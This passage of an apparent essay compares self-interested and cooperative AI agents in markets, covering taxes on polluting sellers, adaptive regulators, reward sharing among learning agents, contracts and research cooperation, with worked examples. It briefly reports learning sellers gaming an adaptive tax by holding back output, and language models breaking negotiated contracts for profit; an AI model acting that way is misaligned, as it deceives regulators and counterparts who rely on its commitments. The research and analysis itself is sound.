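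A single learning firm's strategy depended on how many firms each shopper compared. When shoppers compared only two, it produced very little and charged extremely high prices. When they compared five, it priced slightly below the market and sold a great deal, a strategy that Brusatin and colleagues call dumping. When three or more learning firms shared one policy, dumping was no longer profitable, and they produced moderate amounts and charged roughly the market price.

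Total output was higher than in the original economy for every number of learning firms. But dumping drove rule-of-thumb firms into bankruptcy and made output fluctuate more than in the original economy. Once the learning firms with a shared policy switched to charging the market price, output fluctuated less than in the original. The economies with learning firms also met a surge in consumer spending more quickly and with less inflation.

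These results are encouraging for the self-interest view, but in the stable case the firms shared and updated a single policy, as though they had all bought the same software and pooled their data. When firms learned separately, which is closer to what rivals would do, they split into groups. Some dumped, some charged the market price, and in larger populations some charged high prices. Firms that learned separately earned more than those with a shared policy, but their economy was less stable.

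The output tests also covered only the setting in which shoppers compare five firms, leaving out the least competitive setting, where a learning firm had cut its output and raised its price. The tests compared learning firms with firms that followed a crude rule, so the higher output shows that learning to maximise profit beats not optimising at all, but not that selfish agents do better than cooperative ones.

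### Two sellers who pollute

None of this deals with harm to outsiders, for which the usual prescription is a tax. Suppose that each unit the two sellers make now causes 36 worth of damage to people living downstream. Total surplus was 90Q − Q²/2 without the damage, so it is now

90Q − Q²/2 − 36Q = 54Q − Q²/2.

Total surplus is highest, at 1458, when output is 54. The sellers still produce 60 because the damage doesn't reduce their profits, so total surplus is 1440.

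A tax of t on each unit raises the sellers' cost from 10 to 10 + t. Seller 1's best response becomes (90 − t − x₂)/2, and total output at the Nash equilibrium becomes

Q = 60 − 2t/3.

A tax of 9 therefore brings output down to 54 and closes the gap, although both sellers still care only about their own profits. Giving each agent some concern for the other's profit could also bring output to 54, but the tax doesn't require owners to modify their agents. It also works on agents that are still learning. In the earlier calculation, raising the cost to 19 makes two no-regret sellers end up at 54 instead of 60.

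| | No tax | Tax of 9 | Tax of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 60 | 54 | 36 |
| Price | 40 | 46 | 64 |
| Sellers' profits after tax | 1800 | 1458 | 648 |
| Buyers' gain | 1800 | 1458 | 648 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 486 | 1296 |
| Damage to outsiders | 2160 | 1944 | 1296 |
| Total surplus | 1440 | 1458 | 1296 |

Total surplus includes the tax revenue because someone receives it. The tax of 9 raises it by only 18, while buyers and sellers each lose 342. Whether people see this as an improvement will depend heavily on who gets the 486 in revenue.

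The textbook version of this policy, a Pigouvian tax, equals the damage itself. Here that tax would be 36, and it would leave the market worse off than no tax, because two sellers already produce less than a competitive market would, which happens to offset most of the overproduction caused by ignoring the damage. Under perfect competition, output would be 90 without a tax and 54 with a tax of 36.

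So the right tax depends on how the sellers behave as well as on how much damage they do. If their agents had learned to collude, output would already be 45, and even the tax of 9 would reduce total surplus.

### Rules that adapt

If the right rule depends on how agents behave, a learning agent could set the rule. *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) simulated a fishery in which eight self-interested agents caught four kinds of fish and sold them to a changing set of buyers. Another learning agent, the policymaker, set the prices. Its reward combined the fishers' revenue, the buyers' satisfaction, fairness and the state of the fish stocks. The paper compared the policymaker's prices with market-equilibrium prices, at which buyers spend their whole budgets and all the fish are sold.

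When the policymaker weighted each goal equally, it reduced the fishers' and the buyers' welfare by about 7% each, but the most depleted stock averaged 28.5% below its natural level instead of 34%. The benefit was clearer when fish were scarce. Market-equilibrium prices then led to the permanent loss of a stock in 9.8% of runs, compared with 4.6% under the policymaker and 2.2% when its only goal was to protect the stocks. In the ordinary fishery, a policymaker with only that goal cut the fishers' welfare by about 31% and left buyers slightly better off.

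The policymaker's prices differed from market prices by 170% to 437% on average, depending on the fish. Danassis and colleagues suggest that governments could more realistically adopt a gentler version, and they trained one with a penalty for straying from market prices. Its prices stayed within about 20% of the market's, and both fishers and buyers did better than under the original policymaker. But in that test, the gentler version lost almost all of the environmental benefit. The most depleted stock was 33.6% below its natural level, compared with 34% under market prices.

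Taxes and price controls can also leave some agents worse off, which may lead them to leave the market. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme to prevent this. A regulator taxes some agents and pays the money to others, so the transfers always sum to zero. One part of each transfer depends on what the agents do and changes which action is most profitable. Another part works like a lump sum and makes up any loss, so each agent ends up with at least what it had at the original equilibrium. Each agent keeps adjusting its action in the direction that raises its own payoff after transfers.

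Yan and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, three or more such agents will reach the regulator's target without any of them being worse off. The agents' total payoff at the target must be at least what it was before, since the regulator has no other money to compensate them. In one simulation, 86 firms reduced one another's production costs through research partnerships. Some firms' own profits fell under the scheme, but after transfers, every firm gained.

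As in the fishery described earlier, firms in that network don't account for their real effects on one another's costs. The scheme looks less attractive when firms compete for the same customers. In an example with four such firms, the regulator's target raised all four prices by 8% to 30%. In another example, the regulator's goal combined the firms' profits with the pollution from their output but left out the buyers. Output and pollution fell, and no firm lost money.

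The guarantee that nobody loses therefore covers only the agents inside the scheme. With two agents, Yan and colleagues' conditions are even stricter. For the two sellers, the only target that meets them is the cartel output of 45.

Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to form their own economy, and want people to design it deliberately before it develops by accident. One of their worries is how fast agents can act. Automated trading is thought to have set off the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse, and a similar failure among AI agents could spread to the rest of the economy. They suggest partly separating the agent economy from the human one, for example by giving agents a special currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money.

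Tomašev and colleagues also propose auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same budget to spend on shared resources such as computing power. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a result fair if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Equal budgets would stop richer users from outbidding everyone else, which addresses one objection to measuring welfare by willingness to pay. But they acknowledge that more capable agents could still bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would have no say. They report no test of these auctions.

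### What the rule-maker has to know

The main objection to this approach is that rule-makers don't know enough to write good rules. Danassis and colleagues point out that fisheries regulators have often tried to calculate and enforce the best annual catch but have still failed to prevent overfishing. They add that putting a monetary value on the social cost of an externality can be impractical.

The objection is weak for auctions, because a seller can run a first-price auction without estimating anyone's value, and the 63% guarantee holds whatever those values are. Syrgkanis and Tardos treat this as a requirement of good design, because the designer of an online market can't know all the details in advance or keep changing the rules to fit those details.

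The polluting sellers are a harder case. If the damage is h per unit, the ideal tax is 1.5h − 45, which is 9 when h is 36. A regulator who estimated the damage at 30 would set no tax, and one who estimated it at 42 would set a tax of 18, which would cut output to 48 and leave total surplus at 1440, the same as with no tax. The tax raises total surplus only if the estimate is within 6, or about 17%, of the true damage. Even then, to use the formula the regulator must know the demand for the product, the cost of making it, and how the sellers compete.

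A tax that adapts requires less information. At the best output, the last unit is worth what it costs to make plus the damage it does, so the price should be 10 + 36 = 46. A regulator could start with no tax, observe that the price is 40, and raise the tax until the price reaches 46. The regulator would arrive at the right tax of 9 without knowing demand or the number of sellers.

The sellers' agents can exploit such a rule because they are learning too. They may discover by trial and error that they can push the price above 46 and lower the tax by holding back output.

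The more elaborate schemes need more information. Danassis and colleagues' policymaker observes the fish stocks, the fishing effort, and the buyers' budgets and preferences. It still performed fairly well when the researchers sorted the preferences into ten coarse bands. Fishers' welfare was then about 10% below the market-equilibrium level and buyers' about 12% below, compared with 7% each when the information was exact. Danassis and colleagues acknowledge that a real regulator may not have even coarse demand data, and that the method is useful only for markets that someone can simulate well.

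Yan and colleagues' regulator doesn't need to know how fast each agent adjusts, but it uses the agents' payoff functions, which firms usually keep private and might misreport. Yan and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, in some settings where agents hold private information, no scheme can be efficient, balance its budget and leave every participant at least as well off as they would be without it.

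The damage figure is the hardest to obtain. People who live downstream don't trade in the sellers' market, so no bid or price shows how much the pollution harms them, and someone has to measure it separately. Designers who would rather write concern for outsiders into their agents' rewards also need this figure, and every one of them has to agree to use it.

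## The case for giving agents a share in each other's rewards

In the two-boat fishery, the harm falls on another agent instead of on outsiders, so the drop in the other boat's profit already measures it. If boat 1 receives a share of boat 2's profit, its own reward falls when it crowds the fishing ground, and no regulator has to measure the harm.

Researchers in cooperative AI, a young field that studies how AI agents with different interests can work together, have built on this idea. They argue that where self-interest ruins a shared resource, designers should change what the agents want. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, propose a simple way to do this, called reward exchange. Before the game starts, every agent commits to keep a fraction s of whatever it earns and to divide the rest equally among the others. We call s the self-interest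 share. With n agents, agent i ends up with

s × Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' rewards).

Dividing this by s doesn't change which action is best. It leaves the agent's own reward plus a multiple of everyone else's, and that multiple is the concern weight:

w = (1 − s)/((n − 1)s).

An agent that keeps all of its own reward has w = 0. If each of n agents keeps 1/n of its reward, then w = 1 and they all receive the same team reward. If each of seven agents keeps a quarter, then w = 0.5.

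A designer could also write w into the agents' training rewards without moving any money. The agents would behave the same way, but the principal of an agent that made a sacrifice would be poorer. Under reward exchange, the other principals compensate that principal out of their own earnings, so each agent still maximises its principal's income after transfers.

### How much sharing is enough

Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each agent earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how reward exchange changes one agent's payoffs.

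| This agent's choice | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no exchange | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, no exchange | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate, both keep s | 3 | 5(1 − s) |
| Defect, both keep s | 5s | 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, cooperating is better when 3 is more than 5s, so s must be below 0.6. If the other agent defects, cooperating is better when 5(1 − s) is more than 1, so s must be below 0.8. An agent that keeps less than 0.6 of its own reward therefore prefers to cooperate in both cases. When both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each still earns 3.

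Willis and colleagues call this threshold the self-interest level, the largest s at which all agents prefer to cooperate. It always lies between 1/n and 1, and a high level means a little sharing is enough for cooperation. In this game the level is 0.6, which corresponds to w = 2/3, and at exactly that value an agent is indifferent.

The level tends to fall as the group grows, which can make large groups look harder to reconcile than they are. In one of Willis and colleagues' examples, an agent that cooperates loses 1 and gives the others 3 to divide among themselves. The level is 3/4 with two agents and 3/5 with three, and the same calculation gives 1/3 with seven. But w is 1/3 in every case, so each agent needs the same concern for each of the others whatever the group's size, and has to give away more only because there are more of them.

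Equal shares can also give away more reward than cooperation requires. If three agents are arranged in a ring and each one's cooperation helps only the next, each agent can keep 3/4 of its reward, rather than the 3/5 it keeps under equal shares, by giving the other quarter to the agent whose behaviour affects it. Willis and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds the smallest sufficient transfers, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of agents.

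The level is a demanding standard when agents can cooperate partially. The two boats reach the ideal 45 hours only at w = 1, so their level is 1/2, the lowest possible. But they get most of the gain at w = 0.5, when each boat keeps two-thirds of its profit.

### Testing the threshold on learning agents

The self-interest level of a simple game can be calculated by hand. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by experiment in three environments from Melting Pot, a suite of simulated worlds for testing groups of agents.

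- In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from six patches. Apples grow back faster when more are left in the patch, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers.
- In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean. Cleaning the river earns nothing.
- In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose among mushrooms. A red one gives 1 to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 divided among everyone, and a blue one gives 3 divided among everyone except the eater. Orange ones destroy red ones. Eating any mushroom makes more of the same colour grow.

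Each agent had its own neural network and learned separately. Training followed a curriculum of increasingly difficult stages. The researchers started with one agent and added others one at a time, with no sharing, so that the agents could learn how the environment worked before they had to deal with many others. They then lowered s in nine steps, ending with a team reward. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes, and they repeated the whole process with five random seeds. They chose selfish starting policies because a value of s that can get selfish agents to cooperate is likely to work from easier starting points too.

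The first half of the curriculum produced a tragedy of the commons. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents kept the patches alive in all five runs. With five to seven agents, rewards collapsed because the agents quickly ate everything and nothing could grow back. As in the fishery, overuse was worse in larger groups.

Sharing rewards reversed the collapse. The table gives the group's average total reward around the threshold, with the standard deviation across the five runs in brackets.

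| Self-interest share s | Concern weight w | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 0.4 | 540 (45) | 4173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 510 (48) | 4613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 0.6 | 524 (30) | 4289 (674) |

To find the level, the researchers used Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with a single reference. They used the highest average as the reference and took the level to be the largest s whose average was not significantly lower. It was between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up.

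The Commons Harvest result is fairly clear, because the average nearly doubles between two neighbouring values of s. The Clean Up estimate depends on the researchers' choice of a 10% significance threshold. The p-value for s = 0.29 was 0.06, so the more common 5% threshold would have put Clean Up in the same range as Commons Harvest. The agents had also trained for longer by the time they reached the lower values of s, which could account for some of the improvement.

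In recordings from Clean Up before reward sharing, three agents cleaned the river at the start, left as soon as apples appeared, and came back only when the apples stopped growing. With reward sharing, one of the three cleaned full-time. It picked no apples, and its only reward was its share of what the others picked.

Sharing rewards brought no gain in Externality Mushrooms, and rewards fell slightly as s decreased. Green mushrooms are the better choice even for a selfish agent, because eating them makes more grow and the other agents then eat those too. Agents trained without the curriculum missed this delayed benefit and ate almost only red mushrooms, which lowered their own rewards. This was a failure to learn, which sharing rewards doesn't fix, although it looked like a conflict of interest.

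### Why the threshold beat a team reward

Willis and colleagues (2025) then trained new groups in the first two environments without the curriculum, starting from agents that had only been alone. Without sharing, these groups did not learn to cooperate. They did learn to cooperate with either a team reward or an s at the estimated level, and the estimated level gave the best results in both environments. An s slightly above that level also led to cooperation, but more slowly.

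Surprisingly, a team reward did not come first, even though it is the only one of these settings in which agents are trained to maximise the group's total. Willis and colleagues suggest two related reasons. The first is credit assignment, the problem of working out which action caused a reward. With a team reward, an agent that picks an apple receives a seventh of the reward for it, mixed in with a seventh of whatever the other six agents earn, so it cannot easily tell whether its own action helped. The second is that some agents may become "lazy", because they receive the same reward whether or not they contribute.

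Laziness can arise between the two boats if they split all profit equally. Each then earns the most when they fish 45 hours in total, regardless of who does the fishing. One boat can fish for all 45 hours while the other stays in port, and neither would gain by changing. If each boat keeps even slightly more than half of its own profit, the only equilibrium is for both to fish equally. An idle boat does no harm in this example, but an idle agent in Clean Up may leave the river dirty.

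Willis and colleagues did not test either explanation. Their comparison with a team reward consists of learning curves from five runs, without a significance test. In the main experiment, values of s just below the estimated level did not do significantly worse than that level. The evidence that sharing beats pure self-interest in these two environments is therefore much stronger than the evidence that partial sharing beats full sharing.

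Even in the best groups, the seven agents in Commons Harvest together collected fewer apples than a single agent did alone. Under a team reward, all of them would have been better off if six had waited in a corner while one harvested. Sharing rewards corrected their incentives, but they still had trouble coordinating.

### Letting agents choose the mix

Willis and colleagues had to search for the right s by training agents at one value after another. In *D3C*, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020) let the agents adjust the shares while they learn. Each agent decides how to divide its own reward among the group, starting with 99% for itself. It tries a small random change to this division for a while. If its income after sharing gets worse, it moves the division in the opposite direction. Otherwise, it leaves the division alone. The agents divide exactly what they earned, so sharing doesn't change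 the total reward.

Gemp and colleagues derived this rule from the price of anarchy. Agents can't calculate this ratio for a whole game, but they can estimate an upper limit on it for the small region they are exploring. That limit rises when an agent's losses are growing, so agents use growing losses as the signal to change the mix.

They tested the rule on a road network where adding a shortcut makes everyone slower (Braess's paradox). Four drivers choose between two routes, and if they split evenly, each trip takes 65 minutes. A new road then links the routes. The shortcut is faster for any single driver, so all four take it, and each trip takes 80 minutes. These times result if each route has one stretch that takes 10 minutes per car using it and another that always takes 45, and the new road takes no time and joins the two stretches that slow down with traffic. Selfish learners ended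 up at 80 minutes, while agents using D3C came close to the best possible average.

In a five-agent version of Clean Up, D3C agents earned more than selfish ones, both as a group and individually. Agents that maximised the group's total always settled on three eating apples while two cleaned and earned nothing. The D3C agents took turns, and all of them earned something. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, similarly object that maximising the total can place the whole sacrifice on one agent. They have each agent maximise the logarithm of its own payoff plus the logarithms of the others' payoffs, multiplied by a weight equivalent to w. Raising an agent's payoff from 1 to 2 then counts as much as raising another's from 50 to 100.

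D3C has weaknesses too. In a coin-collecting game, the agents learned to leave each other's coins alone, then went back to taking them for a time before cooperating again. Willis and colleagues (2023) note that D3C groups earned less than fully cooperative ones in some experiments, and that the method doesn't help agents choose between several equally good equilibria.

D3C agents must also announce their rewards to one another, which competing firms would be reluctant to do. Newer methods need less disclosure. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), agents exchange rewards locally in pairs instead of mixing them across the whole population. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), agents see each other's actions but not each other's rewards, and use their own rewards to estimate how well the others are doing. These estimates could mislead them in a market,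 where two firms may value the same outcome very differently.

### Trading shares and signing contracts

Agents could also buy shares in each other's rewards. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, Schmid, Kölle and Matheis (2022) tested this in a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3.

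Schmid and colleagues found that two agents learned to cooperate when forced to split their rewards equally. But both learned to defect when each could choose in every round whether to share, with sharing taking effect only if both agreed. An agent could refuse to share and defect in the same move, so being willing to share did not protect its partner.

Trading stakes in each other's rewards worked better, probably because each swap stayed in force until both agents agreed to reverse it, so an agent could no longer withdraw on its own at the moment it defected. Agents learned to cooperate whether they traded in blocks of 50% or 10%, although with 50% blocks they learned slowly and at first drifted towards defection.

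The results in a small version of Clean Up were less stable. Two or three agents that chose their shares before each episode divided the work, but with three agents the shares never settled. In another test, each of three agents could decide whether to join a common pool that divided its members' rewards equally, and none of them learned to clean. An agent outside the pool can eat the apples that the members' cleaning makes possible. The same problem arises when only some agents in a population are altruistic.

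A contract can attach payments to particular actions instead of sharing all rewards. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) use the same prisoner's dilemma as Schmid and colleagues and add a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 1.5. If only one agent defects, both end up with a payoff of −1.5, so cooperating is better whatever the other does. An equal split of rewards produces the same payoffs, but it requires the agents to know each other's rewards, while the contract requires someone to observe who defected.

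Christoffersen and colleagues analyzed a general scheme in which one agent proposes a contract that sets payments, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, the payments change their rewards for the rest of the game. Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if everyone can see the full state of the game and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the highest possible total reward. The proposer can demand at most the whole gain from cooperation, and it makes that gain largest by proposing a contract that leads to the best outcome for the group.

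The researchers tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total reward at every group size, while selfish agents and agents that could only send each other gifts did not. In one traffic game, an ambulance was stuck behind slower cars that had nothing to gain by making way. Contracts let the ambulance pay them to move, and the group did far better than under selfish training. In the more complex games, standard training often led to poor proposals, so the researchers first trained agents under randomly drawn contracts to teach them what each contract was worth, and only then let them propose and vote. Selfish agents did best only in a harvesting game with two agents, who had enough space to keep out of each other's way.

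### Why a self-interested principal would agree

A principal that cares only about its own income has no obvious reason to share it. In the fishery, suppose each boat's owner must decide whether to commit 10% of profit to the other owner. Each boat's agent then fishes in whatever way earns its own owner the most. The table shows each owner's income after transfers.

| | Owner 2 gives 10% | Owner 2 gives nothing |
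|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 gives 10% | 930 each | Owner 1: 867, owner 2: 963 |
| Owner 1 gives nothing | Owner 1: 963, owner 2: 867 | 900 each |

The choice to share is itself a prisoner's dilemma, because both owners gain if both give, but each does better by giving nothing, whatever the other decides. An agreement that takes effect only if both sign removes the problem, since an owner who signs earns 930 if the other also signs and 900 if not. The agreement must take effect before the agents act, or it will fail as Schmid and colleagues' optional sharing did.

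An agent can sometimes earn more by giving away a share of its reward, even if it receives no share in return. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose agent 1 commits to giving 30% of its reward to agent 2. Agent 1 will still defect, but agent 2 now earns 1.5 by cooperating and 1.3 by defecting, so it cooperates. Agent 1 keeps 3.5, and both agents earn more than the 1 they would each have earned without the gift.

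Agreement is harder to reach when a principal expects to do better without it. Willis and colleagues (2023) give the example of Chicken, where an agent earns 4 if it stands firm and the other backs down, but 3 if both back down. A principal who is confident that the other will back down has no reason to agree. With more than two parties, a principal may also prefer to stay out and let the others restrain themselves.

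Dividing the gains can be another obstacle. In Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, the proposer can keep the entire gain and leave the others no better off than without a contract. In their prisoner's dilemma, the proposer could charge a signing fee of 1, so that it loses nothing and the other agent loses 2, the same as if both had defected. The guarantee also fails if two or more agents can make proposals, because an agent may act to improve its bargaining position at the group's expense. Limiting the size of payments would make the outcome fairer, but could prevent the contract that is best for the group.

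Contracts negotiated between language models have divided the gains differently. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), pairs of models played a board game in which they could trade resources to reach their goals. The most successful type of contract raised their joint reward from 0.77 to 0.89 on a normalised scale. When the board favoured one player, the contracts mainly helped the other, whose average reward rose by 68%.

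*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues for arrangements that selfish agents would accept, because training agents to be kind depends on every developer choosing to do it. The researchers tested six language models in four dilemmas. In single rounds with no agreement possible, every model always defected. They then tried repeated play, reputations, contracts, and a mediator that could act for any player who delegated its choice. Contracts and mediation worked best. When they simulated a population in which the more profitable models spread, cooperation under these arrangements rose. This is encouraging for principals who choose agents by their earnings, at least where someone enforces the contracts.

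Enforcement is easy in these experiments because the simulation itself makes the payments. In the model of Christoffersen and colleagues, agents can't break a contract. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had language models negotiate agreements in words and carry them out over several steps. The models agreed on efficient contracts when conditions were predictable, but under uncertainty they did worse than simple rules of thumb, often agreeing to terms that were impossible to meet or that did not benefit both sides. They also frequently broke contracts for extra profit, even when the terms were easy to meet.

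Owners would need outside enforcement of an agreement to share rewards, especially since each may later gain by withdrawing. Willis and colleagues (2023) list courts, self-executing contracts on a blockchain, and agents that can inspect one another's code before they play. An agreement to share profits also needs reliable accounts, because an owner that hides half of its profit gives away only half of what it promised.

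## The case for a balance between the two

An agent can balance competition and cooperation in two ways. It can show some concern for the others in everything it does, with a concern weight between 0 and 1. Or it can cooperate fully on one activity and compete on another. For example, two sellers could work together on a cheaper way to make their product and then compete for customers. The two approaches can have opposite effects in the same market.

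### One weight for every decision

A mixture helps only when two problems push output in opposite directions, which doesn't happen in the simplest cases. The two boats do best at w = 1, because an extra hour of fishing harms only the other boat. If the two sellers cause no pollution, any concern for each other's profit raises the price and lowers total surplus, so w = 0 is better than any positive value.

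The polluting sellers have both problems, because their market power makes output too low and the damage they ignore makes it too high. If each unit does h worth of damage, total surplus is (90 − h)Q − Q²/2, which is highest at Q = 90 − h. Sellers with concern weight w produce 180/(3 + w). The two outputs are equal when

w = 180/(90 − h) − 3.

For the damage of 36 used earlier, this gives w = 1/3. The table shows total surplus at that weight and at the two extremes, for three levels of damage.

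| Damage per unit | w = 0 (output 60) | w = 1/3 (output 54) | w = 1 (output 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2400 | 2322 | 2137.5 |
| 36 | 1440 | 1458 | 1417.5 |
| 50 | 600 | 702 | 787.5 |

A mixture of self-interest and cooperation is best only when the damage is between 30 and 45. Below 30, the formula gives a negative weight, so pure self-interest is best. Above 45, it gives a weight of more than 1, so full cooperation is the best of the available choices.

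Even there, the advantage of a mixture is small. At a damage of 36, moving from w = 0 to w = 1/3 raises total surplus by 18, or 1.25%. The sellers gain 144 between them and the people downstream gain 216, but buyers lose 342. The tax of 9 described earlier leads to the same output, but the public then collects 486 that the sellers keep here. A mixture has its largest advantage, about 2%, at a damage of 37.5, where the two extremes are equally good.

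The case for a balance is stronger with more sellers. Nine self-interested sellers make 81 units, because competition leaves them little power to hold back output, while nine fully cooperative ones still make 45. A mixture is best for any damage between 9 and 45. At 36, the best weight is 0.625, and total surplus is a third higher than under self-interest but only about 3% higher than under full cooperation, so full cooperation would also achieve most of the gain.

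A lawsuit over American coal involves a similar trade-off. *Common Ownership* (Ederer and Tecu, 2025), a review for competition lawyers, describes how Texas and other states sued the investment firms BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in 2024. Together, the three firms own between 8% and 34% of each of nine listed coal producers. The states claim that these stakes led the producers to cut output, and their evidence includes statements in which producers linked the cuts to environmental goals. In August 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case.

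If the states are right about the cuts, people harmed by coal pollution may have gained while coal buyers paid more. Vives (2020) points out in *Common ownership, market power, and innovation* that competition authorities usually judge by the effect on consumers. They would therefore tend to count only the buyers' loss.

Concern for a rival is also a crude way to reduce pollution. An agent with w = 1/3 gives weight to the other seller's profit but not to the harm to people downstream. It pollutes less only because it produces less, and it has no incentive to install a filter.

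### Cooperating on one activity and competing on another

In *Co‐opetition*, the business scholars Nalebuff and Brandenburger (1997) use the title word for the second kind of balance. They argue that companies create value by cooperating with customers and suppliers, but compete over how to divide it. One of their examples is *The State*, a newspaper in South Carolina that was losing readers to *USA Today*. Its presses were large enough for a big Sunday edition and partly idle the rest of the week. *USA Today* had no weekend edition, so *The State* printed it on weekdays. The two papers still competed for readers and advertisers.

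NYU Stern's *Professor Adam Brandenburger discusses partnerships between rival firms* (2019) gives the example of Samsung, which supplies screens for Apple's iPhone while selling a competing phone.

These examples show that firms can profit from such arrangements, but not whether buyers benefit. Economists have studied that question mostly by looking at cooperation in research. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988) considered programmes such as ESPRIT in Europe and VLSI in Japan, in which rival electronics and computing firms shared early research and then sold competing products. In their model, such firms can spend more on research when they cooperate, although many people expected them to spend less because they would no longer duplicate each other's work.

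Their model fits the two-seller market, without the pollution. Each seller starts with a unit cost of 10 and can lower it through research. If seller 1 does x₁ of research and seller 2 does x₂, seller 1's unit cost is

10 − x₁ − βx₂.

The spillover β is the fraction of a seller's cost saving that its rival gets for free, for example by copying. Research costs each seller γx²/2, so each further cut in the unit cost is more expensive than the last. The sellers first choose how much research to do. They then choose their outputs independently, knowing each other's costs. Seller 1's output at the resulting equilibrium is

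(90 + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂)/3.

The last term is the effect of seller 2's research on seller 1. The research lowers both sellers' costs, so seller 1 gains from its own lower cost but loses because seller 2 becomes a tougher competitor. A seller's output responds twice as strongly to its own cost as to its rival's, so the net effect is 2β − 1, which is positive only if β is above one half.

A seller that chooses its research alone ignores this effect on its rival. Sellers that choose research together, to maximise their joint profit, take it into account. They therefore do more research than they would alone when β is above one half, and less when it is below. The amounts are:

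- alone: x = 90(2 − β) / (4.5γ − (2 − β)(1 + β))
- together: x = 90(1 + β) / (4.5γ − (1 + β)²)

The two formulas give the same answer at β = 1/2, where 2 − β and 1 + β are both 1.5.

The model makes sense only if research can't push the unit cost below zero. With γ = 10, costs stay positive in both of the cases below.

| | β = 0.2, research alone | β = 0.2, research together | β = 0.8, research alone | β = 0.8, research together |
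|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research by each seller | 3.78 | 2.48 | 2.52 | 3.88 |
| Unit cost after research | 5.46 | 7.02 | 5.46 | 3.02 |
| Total output | 63.0 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 64.7 |
| Price | 37.0 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 35.3 |
| Each seller's profit | 922 | 930 | 961 | 970 |
| Buyers' gain | 1986 | 1921 | 1986 | 2090 |
| Total surplus | 3829 | 3780 | 3909 | 4030 |

When spillovers are low, cooperation cuts research by about a third and leaves buyers worse off. When they are high, it raises research by about half, buyers gain, and total surplus goes up by about 3%. Sellers earn more by cooperating in both cases, so their willingness to do research together is no evidence that buyers will benefit.

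The result also depends on the sellers continuing to compete for customers. If they form a full cartel when β = 0.8, each does even more research (4.41) because it keeps more of the benefit. But they make only 49 units and charge 51, and total surplus falls to about 3402, well below its level without any cooperation.

In an erratum with the same title as the original paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected its claim that a full cartel comes closest to the ideal amount of research when spillovers are low. A cartel does more research than independent sellers only when β is above about 0.41, and below that level independent sellers come closest to the ideal.

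The size of the spillover therefore determines whether research cooperation is worthwhile. In the erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin expect the spillover to be larger for general early-stage research than for work on a specific product, and larger when rivals sell a standardised good. Its size also depends on the agreement, since partners with a joint laboratory may share everything they learn.

For learning agents, this kind of balance would mean using different concern weights for different decisions. In the example, the sellers that research together use w = 1 when choosing research and w = 0 when choosing output.

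### When the same weight covers research and output

Shareholders can't easily separate decisions about research from decisions about output. An investment fund that owns part of two rivals gains when either one's profit rises, whether from better research or weaker competition. So in López and Vives's model, the source of the concern weight w, each firm gives its rivals' profits the same weight when choosing research as when choosing output. A larger overlap in ownership means a higher w.

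In the main version, n identical firms choose research and output at the same time. Raising w makes each firm want to produce less, because extra output lowers the price its rivals receive. If there are spillovers, it also makes each firm want to do more research, because this lowers its rivals' costs. Cheaper production encourages output, so total output can rise if the research effect is strong enough. Whether it does depends on the level of spillovers.

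| Spillovers | Effect of a higher w on research | Effect of a higher w on output | Best w for total surplus | Best w for consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Falls | Falls | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | Rises | Falls | 0 at first, then positive | 0 |
| High | Rises | Rises | Positive | Positive |

If demand is a straight line, as in the two-seller market, the low range ends at a spillover of 1/(n + 1), which is one third with two firms and one seventh with six. The high range doesn't exist when research is expensive, as it is with γ = 10 in the two-seller market, because no spillover is then large enough for output to rise.

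Using a single weight for both research and output can lead to a worse result than cooperating on research alone. Suppose the two sellers have a spillover of 0.8, choose research first, as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, and use w = 0.5 for both decisions. Each does 3.75 units of research, almost as much as the 3.88 they do when they cooperate only on research. But total output falls to 55.3 and the price rises to 44.7. Total surplus is about 3680, compared with 4030 when they cooperate only on research and 3909 when they don't cooperate at all.

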